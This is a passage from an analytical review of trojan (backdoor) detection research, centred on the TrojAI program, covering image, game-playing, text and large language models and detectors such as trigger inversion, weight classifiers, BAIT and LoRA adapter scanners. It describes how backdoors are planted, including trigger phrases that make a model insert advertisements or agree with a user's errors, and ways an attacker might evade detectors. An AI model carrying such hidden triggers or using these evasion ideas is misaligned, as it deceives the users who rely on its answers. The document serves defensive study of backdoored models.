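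SRI's approach in these rounds probably didn't depend on the weights. Its published reinforcement learning detector measures how a small change to each part of an observation would affect the agent's choice of action and its estimate of future reward. Lava directly ahead should make a clean agent less likely to move forward. In SRI's example, it didn't have this effect on the trojaned agent, even without the trigger. A classifier trained on many of these measurements can distinguish trojaned agents from clean ones. This works only if the trojan affects how the agent plays without the trigger, which seems likely when the trigger is meant to reverse the agent's reaction to lava.

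The two object detection rounds differ in more ways. The AUC of Purdue's trigger inversion detector fell from 0.96 to 0.93, which could be chance, while the linear detector's fell from 0.96 to 0.52. This suggests that trigger inversion was less affected by the combined changes, but it doesn't show which change caused the linear detector to fail.

### Was trigger inversion the most successful method?

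Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew larger. The safest check is to compare detectors within a round, where they are tested on the same models.

The strongest support comes from the second object detection round, in which Purdue scored 0.93, SRI 0.76 and ICSI 0.75. But the reason may be that the models were more varied rather than larger. Purdue's team points out that the first object detection round had two architectures and one dataset, which favoured meta-classifiers, while the second had more of both. Varied models are harder for a meta-classifier, whereas trigger inversion examines each model separately.

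In the September 2022 image round, the linear weight analysis detector scored 0.99, about five standard errors above the 0.86 of SRI's trigger inversion detector. That round included ResNets and vision transformers, which are not small models. The two approaches tied at 0.96 in the first object detection round. Weight analysis also reached 0.99 in the PDF and Android malware rounds. SRI matched that score on Android malware, but with a higher cross-entropy of 0.29.

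For the image rounds of 2020 and 2021, Reese and colleagues give several scores for trigger inversion but no comparable series for weight analysis. IceTorch's detector was the best in the first round, but NIST's announcement does not describe its method. Trigger inversion worked in these rounds, but it isn't clear that it worked better than weight analysis would have.

The final report also classes some methods as trigger inversion even though they do not search for a trigger. One is SRI's reinforcement learning detector, which its designers acknowledge performs no explicit inversion. The two detectors credited with perfect scores in the first language-model round look for the attacker's intended output or for text that the model has memorised. Like trigger inversion, though, they run the model and examine its responses.

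Trigger inversion has performed better on varied object detectors, while weight analysis does at least as well when there are enough similar labelled models to learn from. Trigger inversion became more important in the later rounds partly because the test teams supplied fewer labelled models. The claim about model size is plausible, but the effect of size is hard to separate from these other changes.

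### What made some models harder than others

The test teams also looked for what affected detector performance within a round. For February 2021, they took the 14 submissions with good scores, ten from the Purdue group and four from SRI. For each detector, they trained a decision tree that used a model's construction settings to predict the detector's performance on that model. They then calculated how much each setting changed the tree's prediction on average.

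The choice of architecture shifted predicted accuracy by 0.54%, and the collection of background scenes by 0.89%. Predicted accuracy differed by only 0.18% between the test and holdout sets, which is further evidence against overfitting to the test set. The accuracy of the trojaned models mattered more, and less accurate ones were harder to detect. The decision trees reproduced the detectors' behaviour well, but the round's settings allowed about 900 million combinations and the teams had only about 300 models, so the analysis could easily have missed effects that depend on several settings at once.

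Most of these detectors probably used trigger inversion, so the small effect of architecture is some evidence that trigger inversion works on different kinds of network. It doesn't show how well the detectors would work on much larger models.

The Indiana team also has a theory of what makes a trojan detectable. It compares the ordinary task with the task that the trojaned model has learned, and measures their total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. Let $b$ be the share of ordinary inputs that the trigger can affect, and $\beta$ the number of triggered training examples for each of those inputs. If the trigger almost never occurs naturally, the team's bounds reduce to approximately

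$$d \approx \frac{\beta b}{1 + \beta b}.$$

With ten equally common classes and $\beta = 0.5$, a trigger that affects every class gives a distance of 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. If it affects only one class, $b$ is 0.1 and the distance is 0.05/1.05, or about 0.05. The theory therefore predicts that a trigger limited to one class is much harder to detect.

It also predicts that heavier poisoning makes a trojan easier to detect, but NIST found no strong correlation between the share of poisoned pictures and detectors' errors in Round 1. The distance measures how different the two tasks are, but a real detector's success also depends on whether its features or search can pick up that difference.

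### Combining detectors

A second detector helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If two detectors' scores are normally distributed with equal spread for clean and trojaned models, and their errors are independent, the best weighted sum of the scores has an AUC of

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{z_1^2 + z_2^2}\right), \qquad z_i = \Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_i),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the second object detection round, combining ICSI's 0.75 with SRI's 0.76 would give 0.84, still below Purdue's 0.93. Adding both to Purdue's detector would raise its AUC to 0.96. These are optimistic estimates, because a weak trojan would probably be difficult for all three.

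Purdue's Ex-Ray combined two methods, using one to check the triggers that the other had found. Many false alarms in Round 2 came from natural trojans, where the "trigger" was a strong feature of the target class. Suppose a face recognition model tells Anna and Maria apart mainly by Maria's glasses. A detector might find that adding glasses to a photo of Anna makes the model label it as Maria, and wrongly report a trojan.

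Ex-Ray finds the smallest set of internal units that separates the two classes. Swapping these units' values between pictures of Anna and Maria should also swap the model's answers. Ex-Ray then finds the units that separate Anna's ordinary pictures from those with the suspected trigger. If the two sets overlap heavily, the trigger resembles a normal difference between the classes, so Ex-Ray treats it as a false alarm. According to Purdue's team, this improved the accuracy of ABS by 17–41%, Neural Cleanse by 25% and a scanner from SRI by 2–15%. An attacker could try to exploit the filter by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class.

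Detectors can also run in sequence, with a slower one examining only the models that a faster one flags. Suppose weight analysis catches 95% of trojaned models and flags 20% of clean ones, while trigger inversion catches 90% and flags 5%. If their errors are independent, the sequence catches 85.5% of trojaned models and flags 1% of clean ones. Among 10,000 models of which 1% are trojaned, it correctly flags about 86 and wrongly flags 99, so about 46% of the flagged models are trojaned. With trigger inversion alone, only about 15% would be.

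Most of this gain disappears if both detectors wrongly flag the same clean models. In the worst case, weight analysis would flag every clean model that trigger inversion flags, and the false alarm rate would stay at 5%. Running the detectors in sequence would then save computing time but would not make the alarms more reliable.

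## Do detectors work on models and trojans unlike those they were trained on?

Most detectors kept much of their accuracy on new models from the same round. They did worse on later rounds with new kinds of triggers, and most could not run in another domain until their developers reworked them.

### New models from the same round

The test and holdout models in a round came from the same process, so moving from one set to the other is the mildest change that can be used to test a detector. For the first nine rounds, the program's test teams took the detector with the best cross-entropy on the test models and measured how much its score changed on the holdout models. They did the same for two ensembles, which combine several detectors' outputs. One ensemble used LASSO, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and the other used a support vector machine (SVM).

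| Task | Rounds | Best single detector | LASSO ensemble | SVM ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 4 | 8% | 52% | 45% |
| Sentiment | 2 | 10% | 56% | 73% |
| Finding names in text | 1 | 8% | 2% | 4% |
| Question answering | 1 | 42% | 91% | 110% |
| Mixed text tasks | 1 | 20% | 48% | 99% |

Single detectors were fairly stable except in the question answering round of 2021, where the best cross-entropy rose from 0.31 to 0.44. Some increase is normal, because the teams chose each detector for its good test score.

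The ensembles were much less reliable. In the same question answering round, the SVM ensemble went from 0.33 to 0.70, slightly worse than answering 0.5 for every model. Reese and colleagues suspect overfitting, made worse by detectors that make similar mistakes. The average correlation between two detectors' answers ranged from 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the round and the set of models. The ensembles had apparently been fitted to the test models, which would also inflate their test scores.

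Combining detectors can still work on new models. A random forest that used five detectors from three teams had a cross-entropy of 0.15 on the holdout models of December 2020. The best single detector had scored 0.30 on that round's test models.

### How much the settings matter

Anyone who retrains a detector for new models has to choose its settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how strongly each new decision tree corrects the previous ones. NIST tested how much these choices affect two detectors with AUCs of 0.99. It varied one setting at a time, trying 128 values across the range the developers suggested. For each value, it retrained the detector and ran it on 119 models.

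That gives 15,232 answers for each setting. The table shows how many were on the wrong side of 0.5.

| Detector | Setting varied | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| ICSI | Features available to each tree | 20.6% |
| ICSI | Learning rate | 10.2% |
| ICSI | Number of trees | 6.0% |
| ICSI | Depth of trees | 5.4% |
| ICSI | Examples needed to split a branch | 1.4% |
| ICSI | Examples needed in a final branch | 1.0% |
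| Perspecta and Purdue | Learning rate | 9.1% |
| Perspecta and Purdue | Depth of trees | 7.5% |
| Perspecta and Purdue | Number of trees | 7.1% |
| Perspecta and Purdue | Amount of noise added | 6.7% |
| Perspecta and Purdue | Number of samples | 6.7% |

The final report describes these as object detection models, but the detectors' scores and the attack settings match the PDF malware round.

ICSI's detector was most sensitive to the number of available features and the learning rate. Its average error rate was about 20% when only the number of features varied and about 10% when only the learning rate varied. The two settings for the number of examples had little effect. For the Perspecta and Purdue detector, the last two rows each come from exactly 1,024 wrong answers, the number eight misclassified models would produce if these settings had no effect.

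A buyer with few labelled models would struggle to find which settings work. NIST left retraining the detectors on other rounds for future work, so it is unclear whether settings that work for one kind of model also work for another.

In a related test on a Perspecta detector for PDF malware, scores varied more for the models that the detector classified badly. A buyer might therefore rerun a detector with several settings and distrust any score that changes a lot, though the evidence for this pattern comes from a single detector.

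### New kinds of trigger

To see whether detectors were too specialised, the test teams took entries from the image rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 and ran them on the other two rounds' models. The joint team of Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers had the broadest success. This table describes how well its better entries did:

| Entry submitted to | August 2020 models | December 2020 models | February 2021 models |
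|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Well | A little transfer | Poorly |
| December 2020 | Well | Well | Poorly |
| February 2021 | Well | Fairly well | Well |

Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the program because the team's later detectors worked on more rounds. However, outside their own rounds, the detectors did well only on models from earlier rounds. The team already had labelled examples from those rounds and could have kept tuning its detectors on them. A buyer needs a detector that works on trojans invented after it was built, and the results on later rounds are weak.

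Other teams' detectors were more specialised. SRI's February 2021 entries did well on the models from their own round but poorly on those from both earlier rounds. An entry from ARM and the University of California San Diego did well on the December models but poorly on the other two sets.

The conditional and multiple triggers that first appeared in February 2021 may explain why earlier detectors did badly on that round.

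Detectors have done better in small experiments that changed only the trigger's pattern. The query-based classifier of Xu and colleagues had AUCs of 0.89 to 1.00 on five trigger shapes absent from its training set. The linear weight classifier also did fairly well when its developers swapped a checkerboard trigger for a watermark. The new triggers in both experiments were still fixed patterns that worked wherever the attacker applied them, without the conditions that TrojAI added.

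Trigger inversion doesn't need labelled examples of every trigger, but its search must cover the type of trigger used in the trojaned model. UNICORN, an inversion method that isn't limited to patches, recovered triggers with an average attack success rate of 96% across eight kinds of attack and nine architectures. That figure measures how well the recovered triggers work on trojaned models. Anyone using UNICORN as a detector would also need to know how often it finds a convincing trigger in a clean model.

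### New architectures

Fewer measurements exist for unfamiliar architectures. The linear classifier doesn't work at all on an architecture it wasn't trained on, while the original papers on query-based classifiers report moderate drops in accuracy.

SRI designed its weight detectors to work on unseen architectures, but it reports their scores only for the rounds it submitted them to, so these scores don't isolate the effect of a new architecture.

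ICSI's team points out that a trojan may leave clearer traces in ResNets than in VGG, an older family of image networks, so a detection threshold that suits one could be wrong for the other. Models with the same architecture can also differ if some have been compressed. Reese and colleagues warn that pruning, which removes weights, and quantisation, which stores them less precisely, can both hide a trojan's traces or create similar ones.

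### New domains

The final report concludes that a technique that works in one domain often fails in another, and that teams needed significant work to move between domains. This is mostly a judgement from experience, because the test teams couldn't run an image detector on a malware classifier and measure its AUC. The inputs and outputs don't match, so the test teams limited their cross-round tests to image classification.

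A general detection method can work in a new domain even when a detector trained on another domain can't. ICSI used the same kind of weight statistics to find trojans in models for malware detection, object detection, text and game playing, but it had to train a new classifier on labelled models from each round.

Trigger inversion needs a different kind of rework, because the search has to match the type of input the model takes. In SRI's work on models that answer questions about pictures, for example, the attacker can split the trigger so that the trojan activates only if a patch appears in the picture and a particular word appears in the question. A search that changes only the picture finds nothing, because the patch has no effect by itself.

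SRI's method, TIJO, searches for both parts of the trigger together. These models get their visual information from a separate object detector, which makes it hard to work back from the answer to the pixels, so TIJO alters the features that describe each detected object while trying different words in the question. On a public set of such models, this raised the AUC from 0.6 to 0.92.

The signal a detector relies on is sometimes missing in other kinds of models. Boston University's team trained a classifier on attribution maps, which estimate how much each part of an input contributes to the model's output. The classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.99 on PDF malware models, but the team doubts that the method would suit object detection, where triggers usually don't produce clear anomalies in these maps.

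The best transfer result comes from reinforcement learning. SRI's input sensitivity detector had an AUC of 0.99 in LavaWorld and, without any tuning for the new environment, 0.98 in Randomized LavaWorld. The trigger, the layout and the size of the models changed between these rounds. But both games involve avoiding lava, so an unusual reaction to lava is suspicious in both, and a task without lava, such as driving, would be a harder test.

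### Natural trojans in image models

Natural trojans are a different problem because nobody planted them. The test teams give the example of a classifier for aerial photographs. Schools often have a soccer field nearby and military bases rarely do, so the model may learn to treat a soccer field as evidence of a school. Someone could then disguise a base as a school by building a soccer field on it.

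JHU/APL began its search with false alarms. It took each team's best detector and listed the clean models that at least half of these detectors misclassified. It found 126 such models out of 1,730 (7%) across the first 12 rounds. It then compared them with 10,000 random groups of clean models to check whether the misclassified models had unusual construction settings.

In February 2021, the setting that stood out was the limit on picture changes in adversarial training, which tended to be larger for the listed models. In the March 2021 sentiment round, half of the 36 listed models had learned from the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 collections used in that round. Neither pattern appeared in every round. JHU/APL also treated a setting as unusual if it passed a 95% threshold, which about one setting in 20 would do by chance.

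These results raise doubts about adversarial training, which the program introduced in December 2020 partly to reduce false alarms. Most detectors misclassified 2 of 72 clean models in the round before the change, compared with 11 of 144 and 6 of 144 in the next two. These numbers are too small to show that adversarial training increased false alarms, but they show no improvement. One possible reason is that the best detectors in the earlier round already filtered out many natural triggers.

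The test teams also looked for natural trojans directly, using the image models of September 2022:

1. Place a patch on the traffic sign or in the background of clean pictures.
2. Adjust its pixels until the model misclassifies as many pictures as possible, preferably as the same wrong class.
3. Measure the patch's attack success rate.
4. Repeat five times for each model, with patches of three sizes in each position.

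Large patches fooled clean and trojaned models about equally often. The small patches on signs were more informative, because they covered 5–15% of the sign and closely resembled TrojAI's polygon triggers. Some had success rates above 80%, but only on trojaned models. When such a patch was for a class the attacker had targeted, it produced the attacker's chosen answer 73% of the time, so the search had effectively rediscovered the planted trojan.

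After setting those cases aside, the teams found similar success rates for clean and trojaned models. No small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. Black patches, random noise and unfamiliar signs were less effective than optimised patches, so simply covering part of a sign doesn't explain the results.

The teams concluded that natural trojans did not appear to distort the program's scores. That may be true for the September 2022 round, but most detectors misclassified only one of its 108 clean models, which left few false alarms to check for a link with natural trojans. The result is therefore weak evidence about rounds with many more false alarms.

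### Weaknesses that depend on the scene

A patch search can't find a weakness like the soccer field, so JHU/APL also tested whether a model's errors depend on the circumstances of a photograph. It fine-tuned a vision transformer on over a million satellite images. For each type of building or site, it compared the model's error rates on two groups of photographs, such as those taken between 8:00 and 9:00 and those taken at other times.

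If the model makes $m$ errors on $n$ images under one condition and $m'$ errors on $n'$ images under the other, the test statistic is

$$S = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n'}\right)}}, \qquad p = \frac{m}{n}, \quad p' = \frac{m'}{n'}, \quad p^* = \frac{m+m'}{n+n'}.$$

The denominator is the difference that chance alone would typically produce. For example, if the model misclassifies 40 of 200 morning images and 320 of 800 others, the error rates are 20% and 40%, and $S$ is −5.3. A single comparison would rarely give a value above about 2 or below about −2 by chance.

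For military facilities, $S$ was −14.3 for the hour from 8:00 to 9:00 and −15.5 for one band of longitudes. JHU/APL tried many time windows and regions and kept the most extreme values, so these values somewhat overstate the evidence, but they are too far from zero to dismiss as chance.

It is less clear whether they identify something an attacker could use. Images taken at different hours may also come from different countries or show different kinds of base. The calculation assumes these factors are independent, so it can't show which of them causes the errors. JHU/APL proposed checking whether models with high scores also cause more false alarms, but left this for later work.

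The search in language models produced even less evidence. The final report has a chapter on natural trojans in large language models, but its experiments use models with planted trojans. They measure attention, or how strongly a model draws on each earlier word as it writes. Attention to a particular trigger word was higher in models trained on that word than in other models. This may help explain planted trojans, but it doesn't show whether natural ones exist or whether a detector would flag them.

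### Is it a mistake to flag a natural trojan?

Under TrojAI's rules, a detector that flags a clean model has made an error, even if the model has a serious weakness. This makes sense if the buyer wants to know whether somebody tampered with the model, but the flag could be correct if the buyer wants to know whether the model is safe to use.

The test teams kept their definition partly because natural weaknesses were less reliable than planted triggers, though they acknowledge that these weaknesses can still succeed at worrying rates. A patch that hides 60% of stop signs from a self-driving car would be dangerous however the model learned to respond to it. Attackers could also evade a rule that counted only triggers with success rates above 80% by planting one that works 70% of the time.

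When a detector based on trigger inversion raises an alarm, the buyer can test the candidate patch on ordinary pictures and decide whether the weakness is acceptable. Weight analysis doesn't produce a patch to test, so the buyer can't easily tell a real weakness from a statistical accident.

### Evasive trojans and unplanted behaviour

In the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, established detectors scored lower on trojans designed to evade detection. Because these trojans were planted, the organisers could still label them, and competitors could learn from examples.

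A fine-tuned model can also behave harmfully in some contexts even if nobody planted a trigger. For example, a model fine-tuned on a company's sales conversations might learn to mislead customers whenever they mention a competitor. This behaviour depends on the input, as a trojan's does, but the training data contains no artificial trigger or deliberately wrong labels.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues and *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* both report perfect scores on LoRA adapters. Those scores don't settle whether a weight classifier would detect this, because in both studies the researchers had planted the harmful behaviour themselves.

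Published tests of whether weight classifiers can detect behaviour that nobody deliberately planted are hard to find, though some may exist. A fair test would need harmless adapters trained on similar data for the same length of time. Without them, a classifier could score well by detecting that an adapter was trained on sales conversations, rather than by detecting the harmful behaviour.

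## What carried over from image models to language models?

When TrojAI moved to language models, it kept testing detectors on withheld models, and comparing a model with the public model it came from remained useful. The exhaustive search for triggers did not carry over, and neither did the large labelled collections. The program built only 194 large language models, about 1% of its collection.

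### Sentiment, names and questions

Between 2021 and 2023, each of the program's text models did one narrow task. Sentiment models judged whether a text was positive or negative, named entity recognition models found the names of people, places and organisations, and extractive question answering models marked the part of a passage that answered a question. The January 2022 round used a mixture of text tasks and did not test summarising, although its name includes the word "summary".

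Most scores in this table come from Reese and colleagues. The August 2023 score comes from Huster and colleagues' paper on the linear detector and is the best score they list for a rival entry. The linear detector scored 0.97.

| Round | Training / test models | Average model size | Best AUC / cross-entropy | Team and method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Mar 2021 | 1,656 / 504 | 13 MB | 0.95 / 0.31 | Indiana, trigger inversion |
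| Sentiment, Apr 2021 | 48 / 480 | 19 MB | 0.94 / 0.26 | Purdue, trigger inversion |
| Named entities, May 2021 | 192 / 384 | 302 MB | 0.92 / 0.30 | Purdue, trigger inversion |
| Question answering, Sep 2021 | 120 / 360 | 325 MB | 0.92 / 0.31 | Purdue, trigger inversion |
| Mixed text tasks, Jan 2022 | 210 / 420 | 252 MB | 0.92 / 0.33 | Purdue, trigger inversion |
| Question answering, Aug 2023 | 120 / 240 | 572 MB | 0.99 / 0.34 | not stated |
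| Large language models, Apr 2024 | 12 / 12 | 12.7 GB | 1.00 / 0.28 | SRI, memorisation score |
| Large language models, Oct 2024 | 11 / 136 | 2.2 GB | – | – |

The sentiment model files are far too small to include a network like BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that takes up about 440 MB. They presumably hold only a small classifier that works on the output of a public language model. The files from May 2021 onwards are large enough to hold complete networks of BERT's type.

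The triggers were single words or short phrases that the attacker inserts in the text. Some phrases were random combinations of words, and others were common idioms. A random combination is unlikely to occur by accident, but a reader may notice it. An idiom is easier to overlook, but an innocent user may type it and set off the trojan. The test teams did not try a textual equivalent of the Instagram filter, such as using a writing style as the trigger.

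Purdue's AUC stayed between 0.92 and 0.94 in all five rounds of 2021 and January 2022. Indiana's fell from 0.95 in the first sentiment round to 0.79 in the second, while the number of training models fell from 1,656 to 48. Indiana's detector may have depended more on labelled examples, although the models also changed between the rounds. Weight analysis remained competitive on text, where ICSI reported 0.95 for question answering in 2023.

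### Searching for a word with gradients

Trigger inversion on images changes pixels in small steps. Words can't be changed this way, because one word can only be replaced with another whole word, such as "film" with "mercury".

Testing every possible phrase is also impractical. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens (words or pieces of words), which can form 28 trillion three-token triggers. Testing them all at 1,000 per second would take about 900 years.

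Purdue's PICCOLO gets around this by replacing the unknown word with a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, so the detector can feed in the average of these lists, weighted by probability. Suppose there are only three words, with the lists (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). With probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the model receives (0.2, 1.7). The detector can then use gradients to shift probability gradually from one word to another until the model gives the wrong answer.

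The words that end up with high probabilities may belong to the trigger but fail to activate it, for example because one word of the phrase is missing. PICCOLO therefore checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of these words, rather than requiring a working trigger. It examines how the network encodes each word and how much the final classifier relies on that encoding. On 3,839 models from three TrojAI rounds and two more elaborate attacks, its AUC was around 0.9. It ranked first in the April and May 2021 rounds.

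A weighted average of words is not something an attacker can type, so the search should end with nearly all the probability on one word. Purdue's later method, DBS, controls this with a temperature $T$. If word $i$ has the score $s_i$, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}.$$

For three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 5 gives weights of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, while a temperature of 0.2 gives the first word a weight of 0.99. Starting with a low temperature would make the search settle too early on a word that doesn't work. DBS changes the temperature during the search to compare many words at first and then concentrate on a few. On models from the rounds of April to September 2021 and 120 models with stealthier trojans, its accuracy was up to 12–43% higher than that of four other methods.

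SRI's team also built TABDet, a query-based meta-classifier for text models. A sentiment model returns a few scores for the whole text, while a named entity model returns several for each word, so an ordinary classifier can't accept both. TABDet summarises the scores by their quantiles, such as the lowest, median and highest, which turns a list of any length into one of fixed length. A single classifier can then learn from models for three different tasks.

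Another signal is attention. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that trojaned BERT models give much more attention to the trigger than to other words, especially in the 1% of attention heads where attention is most concentrated. (An attention head is one of many parallel units that set how much the model draws on each word.) Clean models give the same words no extra attention. The effect appears only when the trigger is in the input, so the detector has to find likely triggers first.

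### "Mercury laboratory thermometer"

The first round with large language models, in April 2024, used models that the test team had fine-tuned from the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. A language model generates its answer one token at a time, so the attacker's target can be any text rather than one of a few classes. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{45}$ different ten-token answers.

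The way the test team planted the trojans made this problem much easier. The fine-tuning data paired each fixed trigger phrase, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer", with a fixed response. Many different words can follow "mercury" in ordinary text, but the fine-tuning examples repeated this one continuation. When Reese and colleagues gave the model only the word "mercury", it completed the rest of the trigger.

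A detector could therefore try each possible first token and let the model generate the other two, instead of searching through every three-token phrase. That reduces the number of attempts from about 33 trillion to 32,000. The planted responses had the same weakness, since the model would often complete them once given the first token.

SRI's detector looks for such memorised sequences. It splits a sequence into a beginning $x$ and a continuation $y$, and computes a memorisation score:

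$$MS(x,y) = P(x,y)\,\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}.$$

The fraction compares how often the two parts occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Suppose $x$ is "mercury", with a probability of $10^{-5}$. In a hypothetical clean model, "laboratory thermometer" has a probability of 0.0001 after "mercury" and $10^{-6}$ overall, so the fraction is 100 and the score is about $4.6 \times 10^{-9}$. In the trojaned model, those probabilities are 0.9 and $10^{-5}$, so the fraction is 90,000 and the score is about $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$, more than 20,000 times the clean model's score.

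SRI generated likely sequences from each model and flagged models with an unusually high score. The detector had an AUC of 1.00 and a cross-entropy of 0.28.

### Searching for the attacker's sentence

Purdue's BAIT also had an AUC of 1.00 in this round, with a cross-entropy of 0.32. It looks for the text that the attacker wants the model to write, not for the trigger. Purdue's team calls this target inversion.

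The idea is that a trojaned model learns to connect the words of the target with one another as well as with the trigger. One of the targets in Purdue's experiments was "Michael! He is the best!" During fine-tuning, the model sees "Michael" followed by the same words many times. If someone later gives it a normal prompt without the trigger but makes its answer start with "Michael", the rest of the sentence is still likely to follow. For a target $y_1, y_2, \dots$, BAIT uses the average probability of the next token over a set of ordinary prompts $x$:

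$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,p(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_t)\,\big].$$

Under certain assumptions about the training, Purdue's team proved that this average stays above a high lower bound for a planted target.

BAIT goes through the vocabulary and tries each token as the start of the answer:

1. Add the token after each of several ordinary prompts.
2. Average the model's predictions for the next token over the prompts.
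3. Keep the few most likely tokens and continue from each of them, dropping sequences about which the model is very uncertain.
4. Flag the model if some sequence has a score above 0.9.

In a clean model, the words after "Michael" should depend on the prompt, so the average probability of any one continuation is usually low. BAIT needs only the probabilities of the model's output tokens, so it can also test some models without access to their weights. Purdue's tests included three OpenAI models that the team had trojaned through the company's fine-tuning service.

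Purdue's team tested BAIT on 125 models, 12 of them from TrojAI, and it had an average AUC of 0.98. Five methods that search for a trigger and a target together averaged 0.61, even after 1,000 steps of optimisation for each model. When the team counted only exact copies of the target as successes, these five methods had a success rate of zero on almost every model, so the team had to accept approximate matches.

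Perfect scores on 12 test models leave a lot of uncertainty about a detector's true accuracy. If six of the models were trojaned, a random ranking would be perfect only once in 924 attempts, so the scores are unlikely to be luck alone. But a detector with a true AUC of 0.90 would rank all 12 correctly about one time in five, assuming normally distributed scores. NIST revised the round and BAIT again scored 1.00 on its first attempt, without any tuning, which is some further evidence for BAIT.

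The results also depend on how the trojans were built. Fixed phrases with fixed responses are exactly what both winning detectors look for.

### Triggers that add an advertisement

The test team responded by making the output less predictable. It used a Llama model to write trojaned versions of the answers in a public question-and-answer dataset. The trigger was still a fixed word or phrase, but now it changed the content of the answer. In one example, the model answers the question correctly and then advertises an invented product related to the question. The trojaned models also made up advertisements that were not in their training data.

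With such a trojan, there is no single sentence for BAIT to find. The model might advertise a pan after a question about cooking and a book after a question about history, so the first word of the advertisement doesn't determine the rest.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a similar test case, in which the trigger makes a model add a fact or comparison about whales after the first sentence of an otherwise normal answer. A second model followed instructions to write the examples, and the trojaned model learned from the answers without seeing those instructions. Only 20% of the training prompts contained the trigger.

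*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses a trojan that is even harder to recognise from the output. The model repeats a user's mistake when the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:". For example, if a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model normally corrects the user, but with the trigger it agrees. Each wrong answer comes from the prompt, so it looks like an ordinary error. Without the trigger, the model still answers about 88% of questions correctly.

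The second detection round for large language models, in October 2024, had 11 training models and 136 test models. The test set was much larger than in April, but performers had one fewer labelled model. Reese and colleagues' table of trigger inversion results has no entry for this round. They credit BAIT with winning "the two LLM rounds", but they give its scores only for the April round and its revision. We can therefore infer little from BAIT's perfect scores about how well it would find advertisements.

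### What large language models changed

The April 2024 round had 24 models, which already took up 305 GB, and performers could see only half of them. They could still subtract the source model's weights, which had helped the linear detector in earlier rounds, because Llama 2 is public. But 12 labelled models are too few for a linear classifier to learn which of the 7 billion weight differences matter.

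The program kept testing on withheld models. BAIT's first attempt on the revised round illustrates why this is useful, since nobody could have adjusted BAIT to those models.

Trigger inversion carried over only in an altered form. Searching directly for triggers did not work well, as the five older methods' average AUC of 0.61 suggests. The successful detectors gave the language model some opening text and examined how it continued.

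### Adapters bring back large training sets

LoRA adapters are so small that it is practical again to train a large number of them as labelled examples. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 parameters, about 0.8% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix.

Adapters take little compute to train, which also helps attackers, who can make a trojaned adapter on a consumer graphics card and share it online. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) report in *PEFTGuard* that the model repository Hugging Face had more than 10,000 adapters by January 2024. They trained 13,300 clean and trojaned adapters for their benchmark, about two thirds as many models as TrojAI built in its whole history.

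PEFTGuard is a meta-classifier that takes the adapters' weights as input and never runs the language model. It reached 99% accuracy on classification tasks and 100% on text generation, with an AUC of 1.00 on both. The benchmark also includes triggers based on sentence structure or writing style, which TrojAI's text rounds left out. Sun and colleagues report that the classifier also detected types of attack absent from its training set and worked on adapters of other ranks and types.

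These strong results suggest that the meta-classifiers from the image rounds can work on large language models, given enough labelled examples.

Sun and colleagues also tested five attempts to evade the classifier, and it still performed well. One attempt added random noise, and the other four used standard methods for making small changes that fool a classifier. An attacker could instead train the adapter from the start to look clean, as Fields and colleagues did with the last layer of an image classifier.

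Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues later trained a detector on 400 clean and 100 trojaned adapters for each language model. Using only 20 statistics per adapter, it perfectly separated the clean test adapters from the trojaned ones. The triggers were the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", which appeared in 1%, 3% or 5% of the trojaned adapters' training examples.

Their other experiments show some of the limits:

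- **Language model.** The detector needs new labelled adapters for every language model. When the researchers compared adapters across models, the choice of language model affected the statistics more than the trojan did.
- **Layer.** The adapters appear to change only one layer, the 21st. On a combined measure of how easy the two groups were to separate, that layer scored 0.79 and the ninth layer scored 0.07. An ordinary adapter may change many layers, and the defender does not know where the trojan is.
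- **Poisoning rate.** The strongest direction of the weight change sometimes reveals the attacker's output. The researchers listed the 20 words that this direction favoured most and looked for words like "HACK". With 5% of examples poisoned, the first such word was at position 4.75 on average. With 1%, it was usually missing from the list.

The clean test adapters came from four of the eight datasets that the detector had seen in training. An adapter for an unfamiliar task might look unusual for harmless reasons. The detector raised no false alarms on the 50 clean test adapters for each language model, but even for familiar tasks, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence.

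*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* compares weight analysis with a detector that runs each adapter on a set of test prompts. Weight analysis avoids two problems with the prompt-based detector, which takes longer with every prompt added and works only if some prompts contain tokens close to the unknown trigger.

### A scanner that needs no labelled models

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which presents a method that requires no training set. The method relies on the observation that trojaned language models memorise the examples used to plant the trojan. With the right prompt, a model may write out one of these examples, including the trigger.

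The scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting text that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings, such as different levels of randomness.
2. Look for strings that keep recurring in the results. The scanner groups similar outputs and keeps the pieces of text that appear in at least a third of the largest group. Biologists use a similar method to find repeated patterns in DNA.
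3. Cut these strings into possible triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and rank them by how they affect the model.
4. Add each of the ten best candidates to 24 ordinary questions and check whether the answers change substantially.

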